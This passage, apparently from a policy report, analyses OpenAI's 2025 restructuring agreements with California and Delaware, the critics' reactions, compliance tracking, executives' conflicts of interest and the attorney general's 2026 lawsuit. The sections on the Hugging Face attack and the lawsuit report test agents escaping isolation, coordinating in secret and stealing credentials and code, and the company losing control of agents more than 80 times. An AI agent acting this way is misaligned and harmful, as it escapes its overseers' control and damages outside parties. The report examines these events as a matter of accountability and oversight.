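A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", according to Not For Private Gain. The group and the former employees had both stressed the Charter, but it is also OpenAI's best-known statement of principles, so a state official who cared about the mission would very likely have asked about it anyway.

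Some terms clearly had sources other than the campaigns. California's agreement keeps both headquarters in the state and mentions OpenAI's jobs and tax payments, none of which were among the campaigns' main demands. Yet Bonta named keeping OpenAI in California as one of his main achievements, along with safety and the proper use of charitable assets.

The agreement also commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company about "serious concerns" over ChatGPT and children, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him on suicide. The lawsuit and the officials' own worries about chatbots may have done as much as the letters about AGI to make safety important in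 the final talks.

Meetings and public statements provide less evidence. EyesOnOpenAI met Bonta in May and could put its case to him directly, but the agreement did not include its main demand. In October Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" because of its discussions with the attorneys general. In May he had credited civic leaders as well, but in October he mentioned outside advice only in connection with the Foundation's grants.

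The campaigns probably affected how hard the states bargained more than which problems they noticed. Both offices already knew that charitable assets and nonprofit control were at risk. They gained detailed arguments from the open letters and public support from the coalition. Without these, the states would probably still have demanded some role for the nonprofit, but might have accepted weaker safety terms. The two offices' internal records could show whether this is right, but neither state has published them.

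### The critics' verdicts

On the day the restructuring closed, Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. The opponents disagreed about whether he had won enough to justify that decision.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. It particularly praised the safety rule and the committee's power to halt releases, but regretted that the mission did not come first in other decisions, such as lobbying. It thanked EyesOnOpenAI, the former employees and the staff of both attorneys general for improving the outcome.

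Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the result was "a lot better" if one assumes OpenAI was already acting like an ordinary company in December 2024, but in some sense "a catastrophe" compared with what its founders had promised in 2015.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible" on the day of the closing. He had expected little from it because Public Citizen had long argued that the nonprofit controlled the business only on paper.

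EyesOnOpenAI also rejected the deal. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. She also feared that other startups would copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. Orson Aguilar, who helped lead the coalition, said the deal had not meaningfully changed the business's influence over the nonprofit that was meant to oversee it.

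Observers outside the campaigns were more cautious. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told the same reporters that the safety committee would have a "pretty active role", but said much depended on its members and their relationship to OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also recognized the safeguards but questioned how effective they would be and whether the deal was fair.

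The critics disagreed more about the people who would apply the terms than about the terms themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that directors with clear duties, enough staff and two attorneys general watching might put the mission first. Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI thought OpenAI's board had lost its independence in 2023 and that no wording would restore it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, fell between the two. He told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence, and hoped that a truly independent body would protect the mission better than one that felt "any pull toward profits".

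## How have opponents tried to hold OpenAI to the 2025 agreements?

After October 2025 the campaigns could no longer block the deal, so they began checking whether OpenAI was complying with it. Because only the two attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreements, the campaigners mostly gathered evidence and sent it to officials, as Public Citizen had done since 2024. They now had more evidence to send, from executives' sworn testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial and from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers.

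### Five signs to watch

In its November 2025 statement on the deal, Not For Private Gain listed five signs that would show over the next year whether OpenAI was using its new structure to serve its mission.

| Sign | The record |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards take their two sets of duties seriously | No public account of how they do this by September 2026 |
| A new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on September 9, 2026 |
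| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | None by September 2026 |
| Staff and experts for the Safety and Security Committee | No public sign of any by September 2026 |
| More openness with the public | Detailed reports on one incident and new outside assessors, but important documents still private |

OpenAI has clearly done only one of these things, adding a director, and the agreements required that anyway.

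The overlap between the boards had grown before Christiano joined. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, so nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. If those nine refused to delay a dangerous model, the nonprofit's main remedy would be to remove them from the company's board, but they would hold nine of the ten votes on that decision.

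Vélez and Vince lead the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Some of these ties matter more than others, since a bank that buys ChatGPT doesn't obviously gain from unsafe releases. But the agreements let OpenAI's own board decide which directors count as independent, and OpenAI has not published its reasoning.

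Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely, but his description left out the nonprofit's power to overrule the company on safety, which was the main thing the states had preserved.

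The best evidence for OpenAI came from the same trial. Zico Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. This partly answers the worry that four part-time directors would never delay a valuable product. However, Kolter's testimony did not make clear when or why the committee acted. The committee already had the power to delay models before October 2025, so the delays may have had nothing to do with the agreements.

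The nonprofit made its first full-time hires, who mostly work on grants, in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Its lack of a chief executive isn't a breach, because the agreements don't require one. But the agreements do require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and it is hard to see how the committee could oversee thousands of employees without staff of its own.

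OpenAI became more open about its models. It published a technical report on the July attack, and on November 16 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. But it had not published the board document that defines the safety committee's powers, or explained how it would carry out the Charter's stop-and-assist promise. By September it had also not published its first annual report on the mission, though the report was not yet late.

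Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI on 20 terms of the agreements:

- **Compliant:** 5
- **Presumed compliant:** 8
- **Partially compliant:** 1
- **Potentially noncompliant:** 3
- **Uncertain or too early to tell:** 3

The eight presumptions are probably the most important result. They cover matters such as the safety committee's contract, the directors' training and the regular meetings with the states. The public can't see most of these, so an outside group can only assume they are in order.

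### Executives' stakes and the letters to Bonta

On May 6, during the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced a new letter asking Bonta to revisit his agreement. The coalition said that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain, that OpenAI had never fully accounted for the charity's assets, and that Microsoft might have hand-picked the board.

To support its charge about Microsoft, the coalition cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. If the messages date from Altman's firing and return in 2023, they are better evidence of how the board was formed than of how it has acted under the 2025 agreements. To support its charge about assets, the coalition cited a "lack of accounting" in the trial record. That is a reason to ask for figures, but it doesn't show that anyone took money from the charity.

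The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the board could act independently. The valuation request was much the same as in January 2025. Bonta had already accepted a deal on the condition that it was fair to the nonprofit, so reopening it would have meant admitting that he might have got the price wrong.

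The evidence on personal stakes was stronger. According to the coalition's later *OpenAI Report Card*, a court filing showed that Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, which was negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. The House Oversight Committee's May letter to Altman cited a Reuters report that an OpenAI co-founder had disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion and financial ties to Altman.

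Later in May the coalition wrote to Bonta about OpenAI's agreement to buy computing equipment and services from Cerebras, a chip company, in a contract that the coalition put at $20 billion. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and asked Bonta to investigate the contract, obtain documents, and find out whether OpenAI had withheld information from his office.

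The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which restricts deals in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. There are several difficulties with using it here:

- Brockman was not a director of the nonprofit in 2026, and Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024, so the section could apply at most to Altman and D'Angelo.
- The buyer was probably the company rather than the charity, and the charity is a Delaware corporation.
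- Such a deal can be lawful if it is fair and directors without a stake approve it knowing the facts.

As with the Midas Project's tax complaint, the stakes show a conflict of interest but don't prove that the deal was illegal. The claim that OpenAI withheld something from Bonta is even weaker, because OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract about two months after the agreement. The coalition would have to show that the talks were far enough along in October 2025 for OpenAI to have mentioned them.

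OpenAI does not appear to have answered either letter publicly. Its likely defense is that independent directors review such conflicts. The House committee understood that the board formed after Altman's return had set up an audit committee to review them, but wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed any details. The 2025 agreements also require an audit committee made up only of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation of who sits on it. If the audit committee examined the Cerebras deal properly, OpenAI could answer much of the complaint by publishing the record of that review.

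### The planned share sale

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. This allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews what companies tell investors before such sales, to demand information that Bonta had not obtained or would not release. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to the SEC, and two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), explained the letter on July 22 in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They urged the SEC to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its structure.

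They warned that the nonprofit's special voting shares let it control the company's board even if it sold all its ordinary shares. Investors could then own a company whose controlling shareholder had a legal duty to the mission and no financial stake. This is a risk for investors, but it might be good for the mission, because a nonprofit with nothing to gain from a higher share price would find it easier to delay a product.

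The coalition's letters to Bonta said that the nonprofit was too weak to restrain the business, while its complaint to the SEC said that the nonprofit's power could hurt investors. Both can be true, because the nonprofit has strong legal powers but its board may be reluctant to use them. Investors would want to know about that uncertainty too.

Aguilar and Bracy also wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit got fair value. That claim is too strong, because Delaware's bankers had analyzed the deal. But neither state has published an appraisal, so outsiders still can't check the price.

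The nonprofit's share has probably shrunk since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. Other shareholders would then need about 86% of the remaining votes to remove a director the nonprofit supports, down from 90%. A large public sale would reduce that protection further.

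Ten Republican-led states had written to the SEC in May with similar concerns. Beecher Local's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* (2026) lists Montana, West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. The states wanted OpenAI to disclose deals that benefited Altman's companies, how the board had reviewed them, and what it had found about his honesty in 2023. California and Delaware, the states with power over the charity, did not sign.

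OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would keep its structure after the sale and argued that the structure let it consider society's interests, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. His assurance addresses the fear that OpenAI would drop nonprofit control, but not the complaints about conflicts.

### Why did OpenAI appoint Paul Christiano?

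OpenAI appointed Christiano on September 9, about seven weeks before the states' deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

The coalition thought the timing made the appointment look like "a PR move". OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and California had announced an investigation days before the appointment. But OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October anyway, so the timing fits ordinary compliance almost as well as an attempt to improve its image.

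The choice of Christiano is better evidence than the date. Not For Private Gain wrote in 2025 that appointing someone with relevant expertise would suggest that the nonprofit took its responsibilities seriously. Christiano clearly has that expertise, and OpenAI could have met the legal requirement by appointing another banker. But a company that wanted to reassure people about safety would also choose a director like him, so his appointment does not reveal OpenAI's motive.

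He can't change much by voting, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. He could have more influence by asking questions, recording objections, or telling the attorneys general about a problem. Whether he does these things will be a better test of the appointment than OpenAI's reasons for making it.

### Checking the report card

In October 2026, a website called *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company's first year under the agreements. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition almost certainly published it. The site mentions "a May 2026 letter to AG Bonta" that "we wrote", and it quotes a line about board oversight that closely matches the coalition's May press release.

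The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". This is a fair reading of the board overlap, although the states had accepted that overlap by asking for only one more separate director. Some of the coalition's other claims are weaker.

| Claim | Source it gives | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI added a director "at the last minute" | OpenAI's announcement and the agreement | Overstated: about seven weeks remained |
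| Altman has over $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI | A news story about a court filing | Well supported |
| OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring | A Fortune article | Misleading: the legal mission did not change |
| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring | A careers blog | Wrong on the dates |
| The safety committee may lack staff | Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement | Plausible, but the September 2026 update is better evidence |

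The core wording of the legal mission has stayed the same since 2020. OpenAI may have dropped the word "safely" from other descriptions of its mission, which is some evidence of its priorities but doesn't change any director's duties.

The coalition's claim about safety teams contradicts its own details. Further down the page, the coalition says the four closures happened over roughly two years, starting with OpenAI's long-term safety team in 2024. That first closure came well before the agreements. The closures still form a worrying pattern, but they can't all be evidence of what OpenAI did after signing.

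### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test of the agreements so far came from an OpenAI experiment measuring how well its newest models could hack. The experiment used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attacking agents stole credentials and copied private code.

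OpenAI had several warnings. Its staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. It was not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

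Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The group was right that these were safety decisions, but it is much less clear that the directors made any of them. If an employee decided to resume the tests and no director heard about it, the rule may not have applied. Even if directors knew, Bonta would need more than a bad outcome to prove that they considered profit.

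The safety committee may be easier to hold responsible, because its job includes overseeing how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. If the committee never learned of the June and July warnings, that would be a serious oversight problem, and if it knew of them and did nothing, that would be harder to defend. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack, but as of September the company had not said what the committee knew beforehand.

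### What did Bonta sue over?

Other officials and campaigners reacted first. On July 31, Public Citizen announced a letter from more than 50 organizations and experts asking Congress to investigate, according to MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026). On August 4, several states warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they would take "decisive action".

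Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office seems to have already been investigating OpenAI before the attack. In June it refused to give WIRED its recent communications with OpenAI, citing laws that protect investigative and certain other files. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the office had confirmed an ongoing investigation to them. It is not publicly known whether that earlier inquiry concerned the agreements.

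On November 16 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

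OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed or faced reports of similar intrusions, but Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's was arguably the most serious, because its agents had coordinated and broken through the company's own defenses.

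Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. He did not claim a breach of the 2025 agreement or of charity law, and he did not mention the agreement in the complaint's introduction. He could have brought the same two claims against an AI company that had never been a charity. But a violation of another law can support an unfair competition claim, so OpenAI's charitable duties could still come up in the case.

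He had practical reasons to do so. He can try to win an unfair competition claim by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without proving what its directors were thinking. The law also provides for penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only 80 incidents, both defendants together would owe about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways, and Bonta also wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices.

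This suggests that the agreements are of limited use against a safety failure. They give Bonta regular meetings with senior staff, but he still needed subpoenas, and he complained that OpenAI had answered them with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents. The agreements may work better against a planned change, such as an attempt to weaken the nonprofit's voting rights, than against a mistake that directors may not have known about.

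Bonta names the Foundation as a defendant, but he may not be blaming its oversight. In the introduction, he treats the charity and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not single out the safety committee. Even if he wins all of these claims, the two boards could stay as they are.

There is no good evidence that the campaigns caused the lawsuit. An attack that made headlines around the world is enough to explain it. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that he had sued because OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). EyesOnOpenAI's letters had mainly concerned assets and conflicts of interest, which the suit is not about. Not For Private Gain's September update was closer to the subject of the suit, but it came out at about the time Bonta opened his investigation.

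### Other laws the campaigners have tried

Some campaigners have also turned to laws that don't depend on OpenAI's history as a charity. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, a developer that violates its own published safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the framework seemed to require. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" but that the safeguards applied only to models that could work independently for long periods.

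In September, The Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a separate, narrower framework in May to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain feared that OpenAI would face no legal penalty for breaking the stricter promises in its older framework. Bonta did not list SB 53 among the grounds for his lawsuit.

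Public Citizen and three other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on November 12, four days before Bonta went to court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) brings their claims under the same unfair competition law. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain is one of the groups' lawyers. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, so the groups will have to show such a loss before a court considers their claims about the public's losses.
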